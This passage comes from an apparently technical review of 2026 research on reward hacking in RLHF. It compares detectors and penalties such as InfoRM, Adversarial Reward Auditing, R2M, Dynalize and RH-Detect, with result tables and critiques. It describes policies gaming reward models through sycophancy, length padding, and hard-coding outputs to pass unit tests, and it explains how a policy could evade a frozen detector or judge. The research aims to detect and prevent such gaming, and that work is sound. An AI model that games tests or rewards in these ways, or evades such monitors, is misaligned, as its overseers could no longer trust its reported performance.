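| Mistral 7B | 31.5 / 19.4 | 42.0 / 20.3 | 50.7 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.5 / 28.1 | 34.8 / 19.6 | 51.2 / 17.0 | 31.6 / 27.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8 / 20.8 | 43.6 / 17.9 | 62.4 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 26.0 |

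The penalty helped most on the harmless prompts, where policies trained against InfoRM alone still showed some exploitation. A KL penalty worked nearly as well there but limited the policies' improvement on helpful prompts. For two of the four models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, InfoRM without any penalty lost more comparisons than it won on harmless prompts against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty.

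Once the distance is part of the reward, training directly reduces it, so a low share of flagged responses no longer shows that exploitation has stopped. Judging the policy then requires a separate measure, such as the win rates in the table.

### When an outlier is a better answer

RLHF is supposed to change how a model answers, so an unusual response may be an improvement. Suppose the starting model always answers the carpet question with a cleaning recipe, and the trained policy learns to ask first whether the carpet is wool, which could prevent damage. If the vectors for the starting model's answers hardly vary in the direction that represents asking a question, the new answer will have a large Mahalanobis distance. The detector would then flag it, and the penalty would discourage it.

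Miao and colleagues prove that their penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic form of reinforcement learning, which lowers the reward for kinds of responses the starting model rarely writes. This is sensible when the reward model is unreliable on such responses, but it penalizes good ones as well as bad ones. In the experiments, the trained policies' normal responses mostly stayed close to the starting model's. However, "normal" meant that GPT-4 had not found the listed symptoms, and the policies may not have learned any very different kind of good answer. In a stronger test, people would judge the flagged responses, including some from a policy that had learned a new skill.

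Exploitation can also look normal. Like conflict-aware sampling, the detector would probably miss flattery that the starting model already writes often.

### A Hacker and an Auditor

A detector can learn from examples of exploitation instead of treating distance from the starting model as a warning. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) generates these examples with a policy called the Hacker. A classifier called the Auditor takes the reward model's internal vector for a response and estimates the probability A that the response is genuine. The reward model stays fixed.

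The Hacker starts as a copy of the model from before RLHF and trains on

reward = score + 0.5 · log A,

with a KL penalty to keep its text plausible. A response that the Auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine loses only 0.05 points, while one at 1% loses 2.3. The Hacker therefore does best with responses that score highly and also look genuine to the Auditor.

The Hacker and the Auditor train in turns. At first the Auditor updates once for every five Hacker updates. After 200 steps, it updates only when its average estimate for recent Hacker responses exceeds 0.5, which means the Hacker is fooling it. The Auditor also keeps training on up to 1,000 earlier responses that fooled it, so it does not forget old exploits while learning new ones.

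### Choosing negatives by direction and excess reward

The Auditor's genuine training examples are responses that annotators preferred, checked against a measure of correctness for each task. Exploitative examples are harder to choose because some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are good. The method selects the exploitative ones by making two comparisons with the annotated pair for the same prompt.

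One comparison asks whether the response scores higher than the preferred one:

G = max(0, (Hacker's score − preferred score) / |preferred score − rejected score|).

The other compares directions. The preferred direction runs from the internal vector of the rejected response to that of the preferred one. C is the cosine of the angle between this direction and the direction from the rejected response to the Hacker's, so it is 1 when they match and 0 when they are at right angles. The method favours Hacker responses with high values of

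S = (1 − C) · G.

Suppose the rejected response is at (0, 0) with a score of 1, and the preferred response is at (2, 0) with a score of 3. The Hacker writes two responses that score 5, so G is 1 for each. The one at (4, 3) lies mostly in the preferred direction, with C = 0.8 and S = 0.2. The one at (0, 3) has C = 0 and S = 1, so the method is more likely to treat it as exploitative. Any response that scores below 3 has S = 0, whatever its direction.

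This selection judges responses by the annotators' preference. If they preferred the first response in a pair because it flattered the user, a more flattering response from the Hacker would lie in the preferred direction and get a low S. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss exploits in the preferred direction and errors in the preference data.

### Gating the reward

Once trained, the Auditor stays fixed, and an ordinary policy trains on the gated reward

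gated reward = score · A^γ,

where γ controls how strict the gate is. A response with a score of 4 and an Auditor probability of 0.2 gets 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 if γ is 1. A response with a score of 3 and a probability of 0.9 gets 2.7, so training now favours the lower-scoring response. With γ = 2, the rewards are 0.16 and 2.43.

Multiplication raises negative scores instead of lowering them. A response with a score of −4 and a probability of 0.2 gets −0.8, so looking exploitative raises its reward by 3.2 points. This matters because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. If the developer subtracts 5 from both scores in the first example, they become −1 and −2. The subtraction doesn't change their order before gating, but with γ = 1 the gated rewards are −0.2 for the suspected exploit and −1.8 for the genuine answer.

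The paper does not discuss this case. It reports average scores of 0.91 and 0.89 for high-scoring responses, so the scores may have been scaled to lie between 0 and 1, which would avoid the problem. Anyone applying the formula to a typical Bradley–Terry reward model would need to rescale the scores first, or subtract a penalty instead of multiplying.

### Results on sycophancy, length and test gaming

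Beigi and colleagues tested three kinds of exploitation. They measured sycophancy by how often a policy gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed, and length bias by the number of tokens in its summaries. The third kind was gaming in programming tasks, where the policy could see the unit tests for its code. GPT-4 judged whether the policy had written code that passed the tests without solving the problem, for example by returning the expected outputs directly.

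The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. ODIN is a reward model that uses two output layers to separate length from quality. In the retraining row, the researchers used the Hacker's responses to retrain the reward model instead of training an Auditor.

| Training method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Summary length | Test gaming | Programs passing hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
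| Starting model | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Plain PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Reward model ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| ODIN | 48.4% | 67.2 | 192 | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| Retraining on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
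| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Adversarial Reward Auditing reduced sycophancy almost to the starting model's level while keeping nearly all the helpfulness that plain PPO gained. It also reduced test gaming the most, although the policy still gamed the tests almost five times as often as the starting model. The results for Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B followed the same pattern.

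Comparing the method with plain PPO exaggerates the gate's contribution, because the gated policy also had a KL penalty. PPO with a KL penalty is a fairer baseline, and the gated policy still scored 17 points lower on sycophancy and 25 lower on test gaming. The comparison with retraining is even more informative, because both methods used the Hacker's responses. The Auditor lowered sycophancy by 7 points more than retraining did, and test gaming by 14 more. This supports using adversarial examples to build a separate detector as well as to correct the reward model.

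### How the Auditor tells exploits apart

Adversarial Reward Auditing tested detection on 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses with similarly high scores. On average, the Auditor assigned a 0.89 probability of being genuine to the genuine responses and 0.21 to the exploitative ones. GPT-4, which read only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34.

The genuine responses, like the Auditor's positive training examples, were ones that annotators had preferred. The negative examples came from the Hacker, so an Auditor could do well partly by recognising text from a model trained with reinforcement learning. The policies' good helpfulness and programming results suggest that the Auditor did not reject all such text, but a more direct test would use good responses written by an optimised policy.

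The Auditor's reported error rates don't match its reported AUROCs. Depending on the kind of exploitation, it misclassified 4% to 7% of one class and 5% to 9% of the other. Any detector with these error rates has an AUROC of at least 0.85, but the paper reports AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.84. The two sets of figures must come from different tests, and the AUROCs are safer to rely on because they imply worse performance.

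Varying how the method chose negatives showed that excess reward mattered more than direction:

| How the method chose negatives | Average AUROC | Sycophancy | Test gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.58 | 49.2% | 39.6% |
| Direction only | 0.70 | 41.0% | 25.8% |
| No filter | 0.74 | 40.3% | 27.9% |
| Excess reward only | 0.78 | 38.1% | 21.7% |
| Task measures confirmed the exploit | 0.80 | 37.2% | 19.8% |
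| Direction and excess reward | 0.82 | 36.4% | 18.4% |

The direction term adds only 0.04 to the AUROC, so a developer could leave it out with little loss in detection performance. To check whether the Auditor had merely learned the preferred direction, the researchers built a test in which exploits lay in that direction and genuine responses did not. A simple detector based on the direction fell to 0.43, below chance, while the full Auditor still reached 0.79.

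A γ of 2 worked best for sycophancy and length, and 3 worked best for programming. Higher values reduced exploitation further, but the stricter gate also took too much reward away from genuine answers. Training the Hacker directly on the gated reward worked less well than the objective described above. The share of its responses that were confirmed exploits fell from 71% to 44%, because good answers also earn a high gated reward and the Hacker began to write more of them.

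### Transfer between kinds of exploitation

A Hacker trained only on programming was never rewarded for sycophancy, but its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Similarly, one trained only on sycophancy gamed tests 28.3% of the time, up from 4.2%, without being rewarded for it.

Detection transferred less evenly. Auditors trained on sycophancy detected length exploitation, and vice versa, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77. When either the training or the test involved programming, AUROCs were only 0.55 to 0.62.

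Even so, training with an Auditor trained only on sycophancy reduced test gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%. Detection this weak probably doesn't explain the whole reduction. The gate shrinks every score whose probability is below 1, which strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward. In the main experiments, a KL penalty without any Auditor had cut test gaming on Llama-2-7B to a similar 47.9%. The transfer between sycophancy and length is more convincing, because detection worked there too. An Auditor trained on length reduced sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%, and one trained on sycophancy cut summaries from 347 tokens to 178.

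### Ground truth, a frozen Auditor and small models

The method needs no labels for exploits, but it needs a measure of correctness to check the genuine examples. Hidden tests work for code, and reference answers work for factual questions. No such measure exists for much of what people ask a chatbot, including the kind of personal advice that went wrong in GPT-4o. A developer could use the annotators' choices without a check, but the Auditor would then learn to treat whatever the annotators preferred as genuine. All three exploits in the experiments were well known and easy to measure, so the results are little evidence of how well the Auditor would detect an unfamiliar one.

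A policy could learn to exploit a frozen Auditor, just as it can a retrained reward model, which Beigi and colleagues describe as "a one-time fix that the policy can eventually route around". They argue that the Auditor will hold up because it has already faced a Hacker trained to evade it, whereas an ordinary policy applies milder pressure. But the policy was penalized less than the Hacker for moving away from the starting model (a KL coefficient of 0.05 versus 0.1). Training a new Hacker against the finished Auditor would test the argument directly.

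All the policies had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The best Auditor size increased with the difficulty of the exploit, from 25 million parameters for length to 50 million for test gaming. More capable policies may find subtler exploits, and these experiments do not show whether a small classifier could detect those.

### R2M: giving the reward model the policy's activations

Both detectors read the reward model's activations. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, which instead feeds the policy's activations into the reward model so that the scores can adapt as the policy changes. R2M is meant to keep the reward accurate during training and does not label responses as exploitative.

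For each response, R2M collects the vectors that the policy's last layer computes for every token. An attention module extracts the information most relevant to the reward model's own vector for that response. R2M then mixes this information with the reward model's vector and computes a score from the mixture. At the start of training, R2M uses only the reward model's vector. The policy's share then grows gradually, reaching half midway through training.

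The attention module and the final scoring layer also keep learning. For each prompt, R2M takes the responses with the highest and lowest scores, treats them as winner and loser, and trains on the pair with the Bradley–Terry loss. A second loss term widens the differences between scores. This needs no new annotations, but it can reinforce the reward model's mistakes. If the bleach answer has the highest score, R2M labels it the winner and raises its score further.

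Accuracy on held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback nevertheless rose from 72.3% to 78.6% with a Llama 3 policy, so the method did more than repeat its own errors. With RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group, the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 also rose, from 28.4% to 34.5%, and its answers became slightly shorter. Updating only the scoring layer, without the policy's activations, gave a win rate of 31.0%. Replacing the activations with random noise gave 25.4%, which is good evidence that they contain useful information.

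These results don't show how much exploitation R2M prevents, because Huang and colleagues mainly report win rates and accuracy. R2M also gave higher rewards during training, but this is weak evidence because the reward model itself was changing. The design also introduces a new risk, because a policy's score no longer depends only on the text a user would read. Two policies could write the same answer and receive different scores because their activations differ.

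## Dynalize: penalties written while the policy trains

A score computed from activations can flag a response without showing what is wrong with it. A person could often name the problem by reading the response, but a training run produces far too many to read. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) use a language model to do the reading instead. Their method, Dynalize, looks for habits in the responses that seem to raise the reward model's scores and penalises them while the policy is still training.

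### How a penalty changes the reward

At each training step, the policy writes 16 responses to each of 32 prompts. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads two responses to each of 16 prompts from the previous step, along with their reward-model scores. It looks for faults in the responses that scored above the average for their prompt, since training already discourages the others. It may then propose a penalty, a short description of a fault that a judge can check in a single response, such as asking two or more questions at once. Dynalize adds at most one penalty at a time, and only if the fault appeared under at least two prompts and no active penalty covers it.

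A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every response against all the active penalties. The reward at step t is

r_t(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ · Σ hⱼ(x, y),

where r_RM is the reward model's score, hⱼ is 1 if the judge finds fault j and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the active penalties. Baldo and colleagues set λ to 0.5.

Suppose two counselling replies to the same message score 1.4 and 0.9. The first opens with "Okay, so" and asks three questions at once, and each habit has an active penalty that subtracts 0.5. Its reward falls to 1.4 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.4, while the other reply stays at 0.9, so training now favours the second reply. Because Dynalize subtracts its penalties, they also lower negative scores, unlike the Auditor's multiplicative gate.

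Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% preference. A habit that raises the score by more than 0.5 therefore still brings a net gain. This may be one reason the most common faults became rarer in the experiments but never disappeared.

Training compares each response with the average of the 16 responses to its prompt, so a penalty that applies to all 16 changes nothing. If 15 of them have the fault, the one without it gains 0.47 relative to the average and the others lose only 0.03 each. The penalty works only while the policy still writes some responses without the fault, so it helps to find faults early.

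But GLM reads only 32 of the 512 responses in a batch. If a fault occurs independently in 20% of responses, it will almost always appear under two or more prompts in the sample. At 5%, this happens 47% of the time, and at 1%, only 4% of the time. Dynalize also drops a penalty when none of the sampled responses triggers it, so the fault can return. It added a penalty for excessively long stories at step 25, dropped it, and added it again at step 45.

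### Two tasks over 200 steps

In the counselling task, the policy writes a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and the reward model is a Bradley–Terry model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In the creative-writing task, the policy writes short stories, and the reward model is a public Bradley–Terry model trained on people's preferences between stories. Both policies started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

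Two external benchmarks served as proxies for response quality. MindEval simulates conversations with 50 patients and rates the counsellor from 1 to 6 on five criteria. EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates 96 stories and converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. GLM 5.2 was the judge for both. In the table, "late" means the average over checkpoints from steps 150 to 200.

| | Counselling, reward model alone | Counselling, Dynalize | Stories, reward model alone | Stories, Dynalize |
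|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best benchmark score | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Late benchmark score | 3.39 | 3.84 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Benchmark score at step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Late reward-model score | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

Plain training reached higher reward-model scores in both tasks, but its benchmark scores rose and then fell. With Dynalize, benchmark scores rose for longer and fell only slightly from their peak.

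Stopping plain training at its best checkpoint would have recovered about two thirds of Dynalize's late lead in counselling and 60% of it in creative writing. But finding that checkpoint requires a trustworthy benchmark, and Dynalize doesn't use one during training.

### "Okay" and "galactic"

GLM wrote 20 penalties in the counselling run and 15 in the creative-writing run. The counselling penalties covered things such as long restatements of what the patient had just said, unrequested explanations of how an exercise works, and menus of options. The creative-writing penalties covered things such as escalation to cosmic stakes, characters who lecture each other on philosophy, and sceptics who change their minds after one short speech.

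Some of these habits are harmless in a single response. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, the share grew the same way until a penalty covering this opening took effect. The policy may also replace one habit with another, as in the reward bias substitution described earlier. In one published reply, the Dynalize-trained policy opens with "Got it", which looks much like the conversational filler that GLM had penalised.

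By the end of the plain run, almost every creative-writing story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The policy's reasoning changed too, even though the reward model doesn't score it. The share of reasoning texts that named r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%. Baldo and colleagues suggest that rewarded patterns can spread this way because the reasoning influences the final response. Repetitive reasoning could make it harder to monitor what a model is doing.

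More than 90% of the plain counselling policy's final replies had at least one of the 20 faults, and the average reply had more than four. With Dynalize, the average was below two. The lower average is weak evidence of better replies, because the Dynalize policy was trained against the same list and judge. The growth of these faults in the plain run is more informative, because that run's training didn't use the list.

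### Longer conversations

In the main experiment, the counselling policy wrote one reply at a time, so the reward model was never given a conversation in which the policy had already begun five replies with "Okay". Baldo and colleagues also trained a policy to continue its own conversations for up to four replies, with another language model playing the patient. The reward model could then, in principle, give repetitive replies a lower score.

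This didn't prevent exploitation. With the reward model alone, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept rising. The MindEval score stayed high with Dynalize. GLM wrote 13 penalties in this run, several of them for familiar faults, such as asking multiple questions at once and offering options inside a question.

### Retraining the reward model on the discovered faults

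The penalties and the responses that triggered them could also serve as training data for a better reward model. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new counselling pairs. The preferred response in each pair triggered no penalty and scored above the 75th percentile, while the rejected response to the same prompt triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original training examples and trained a new reward model. Its test accuracy was 78.61%, almost the same as the original's 78.48%.

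Training the policy against the new reward model failed in the same way: the MindEval score rose and then fell. Adding Dynalize again gave better results. Baldo and colleagues say the 15 penalties from this run were mostly different from the original ones. They conclude that correcting known biases is not enough, because the policy is likely to find others.

The list of penalties suggests a more mixed result. At least six of the 15 closely match original ones, including those for stacked questions, long restatements and explanations of clinical rationale, so retraining had not fully removed those weaknesses. Others were new, including one for replies that were too short, such as "Night." Most of the original penalties were for added length, so the new reward model may have learned to favour brevity too much, as the newer models in Fein and colleagues' audit seemed to.

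The retraining may also have failed because of the choice of pairs. The preferred responses already had high scores, so the original reward model probably ranked many of the new pairs correctly and had little to learn from them. Adv-RM instead retrained on responses that its target reward model had overrated, and its policies then improved for longer before quality fell. The Dynalize result shows that this way of retraining failed, but pairs that the reward model had misranked might have worked better.

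### Do the benchmarks measure quality?

The claim that Dynalize improves quality depends on the two benchmarks, because no people compared the final policies' responses. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients in MindEval and judged both benchmarks. A policy trained to avoid what GLM penalizes might score well on them for that reason alone. To check this, Baldo and colleagues had two other language models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rate the same counselling conversations. Dynalize's late lead was 0.46 and 0.64 points with these judges, and 0.45 with GLM. They didn't repeat this check for creative writing.

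Even when three language models agree, they may share a bias toward short, informal replies. *MindEval* (2025) itself used Claude Haiku 4.5 to play the patients and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge, so its published scores aren't directly comparable with those from the Dynalize experiments. Three of the researchers behind Dynalize also helped create MindEval.

About half of Dynalize's late lead in counselling came from one of the five criteria, which measures whether replies sound natural and avoid formulaic phrasing. Replies scored 2.52 on this criterion with plain training and 3.66 with Dynalize. On clinical accuracy and competence, they scored 3.54 with plain training and 3.73 with Dynalize. The evidence that Dynalize prevents repetitive writing is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improves the counselling.

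The counselling experiment is also hard to repeat. It used a proprietary reward model and private conversations that the researchers, several of whom work at the company Sword Health, will not release, to protect patient confidentiality. The creative-writing experiment would be easier to replicate independently because it used public prompts and a public reward model.

### When a penalty or its judge is wrong

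A penalty can also suppress something that people value. The counselling reward model learned from clinical psychologists, but the paper reports no clinical review of the penalties that override it. One penalty targets replies that qualify an observation with phrases such as "tell me if this misses the mark", which a psychologist might consider good practice in some conversations. GLM infers what the reward model favours from a small sample of scores. Unlike RewardExplainer, it does not edit responses to test each inference.

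Similar penalties can also add up, despite the check for duplicates. Five of the 20 counselling penalties are for unnecessary explanations of symptoms or techniques. If all five were active, a reply that explained why a breathing exercise works could lose 2.5 points for essentially one fault.

The policy could also learn to exploit the judge by rewording a habit so that the judge doesn't recognise it. The paper gives no error rates for the judge, and even a low rate could matter with many penalties. If the judge had a 3% false-alarm rate for each of 20 penalties and its errors were independent, 46% of faultless replies would trigger at least one penalty. Two other papers from 2026 measured how reliably exploitation can be detected from outputs, but for other kinds of evaluator and task.

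### The Evaluator Stress Test

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, look for exploitation by rewriting a response and scoring it again. Their test makes five versions with different formatting, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points, and five that keep the format but paraphrase the content or extract its main points. It then computes

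G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content + ε),

where each Δ is the original score minus the average score of the rewritten versions, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a response scores 8, the reformatted versions average 6.5 and the versions with changed content average 7.5, G is 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5) = 0.75. The test flags the response because G is above 0.6.

This statistic can be unreliable. A paraphrase of a good answer should score about as well as the original, so Δ_content is near zero and even a small formatting effect makes G large. If the paraphrases score higher than the original, G can exceed 1. In one of the paper's examples, the two differences are 0.31 and −0.12, and G is about 1.6.

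The full system combines the stress test with two other detectors, one that tracks whether the evaluator's scores still correlate with human ratings and one that looks for correct answers reached through invalid reasoning. On 1,200 human-labelled examples, the combination caught 75.2% of the exploitation, and 71.7% of its flags were correct. The abstract instead gives 78.6% and 74.2%, which match the results for summaries judged by GPT-4. Reported false-alarm rates were 5.1% to 6.2%, and 3.2% in a separate test on genuine improvements. When models trained to evade the stress test, the false-alarm rate rose to 12.3%.

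Reformatting reveals little about problems with content. On its own, the stress test caught only 12% of sycophantic agreement, 14% of confident hallucinations and 18% of invented citations. The combination caught 71% to 75%, mostly because of the correlation tracker. Akter and colleagues say the system needs human labels mainly for calibration, but it is unclear how it could keep tracking agreement with people without new labels.

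Like Dynalize, the system can intervene during training, for example by lowering scores for exploitative formatting or switching between judges. This raised the policy's win rate, as judged by people, from 52.1% to 60.4%, while the same extra computation without the detector raised it to 54.2%. The Dynalize experiments lack this kind of human evidence, but the evaluators in the language experiments here were prompted language models rather than reward models fitted to comparisons. The paper's other experiments used agents in games and simulated control tasks.

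### RH-Detect

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can recognise reward hacking without special training. Its benchmark contains 92,761 entries from eleven public datasets. In the main test, each detector read 5,021 prompts and responses from six of these datasets, one at a time, and estimated the probability of reward hacking. An estimate of at least 50% counted as a flag.

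The table shows the five models that could be tested on all six datasets. The detection rates are calculated from the published accuracies, the false-alarm rates and the 51% share of hacked responses.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 90% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 89% | 2.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 86% | 6.4% |
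| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 79% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 85% | 35.3% |

Exploitation is usually much rarer than in this benchmark. If 1% of responses were hacked, only 29% of Gemini's flags would be correct at these rates.

Two of the six datasets, MALT and TRACE, contain long records of agents using tools for software and research tasks. The four stronger models were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on these two datasets than on the other four. Qwen's detection rate works out to about 70% on the two and 94% on the other four. The two groups of datasets also differ in record length, task and labelling method, so tool use may not be the cause.

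The other four datasets contain short coding and writing tasks, mostly attempted by models that researchers had prompted to cheat. In the main test, most hacks exploit tests, grading code or scoring rules described in the prompt, not a learned preference reward model. The detection rates therefore don't apply to Dynalize's judge, which looks for much subtler faults than a program overwriting its own tests.

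Training a detector on known examples doesn't guarantee that it will recognise new ones. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on five datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth. The average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but the AUROC on School of Reward Hacks fell from 0.869 to 0.729. Dynalize could have an advantage here because it can add new descriptions during training.

A detector that reads one response at a time would also miss a habit such as beginning most replies with "Okay". GLM can detect it because it reads responses to many prompts together with their scores. Quan and colleagues cite earlier work on TRACE in which detection improved when the judge was given groups of contrasting examples. But once GLM has written a penalty, Dynalize's smaller judge applies it to one reply at a time. Clinicians could label a sample of counselling replies for the same faults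 to measure how often that judge is wrong.
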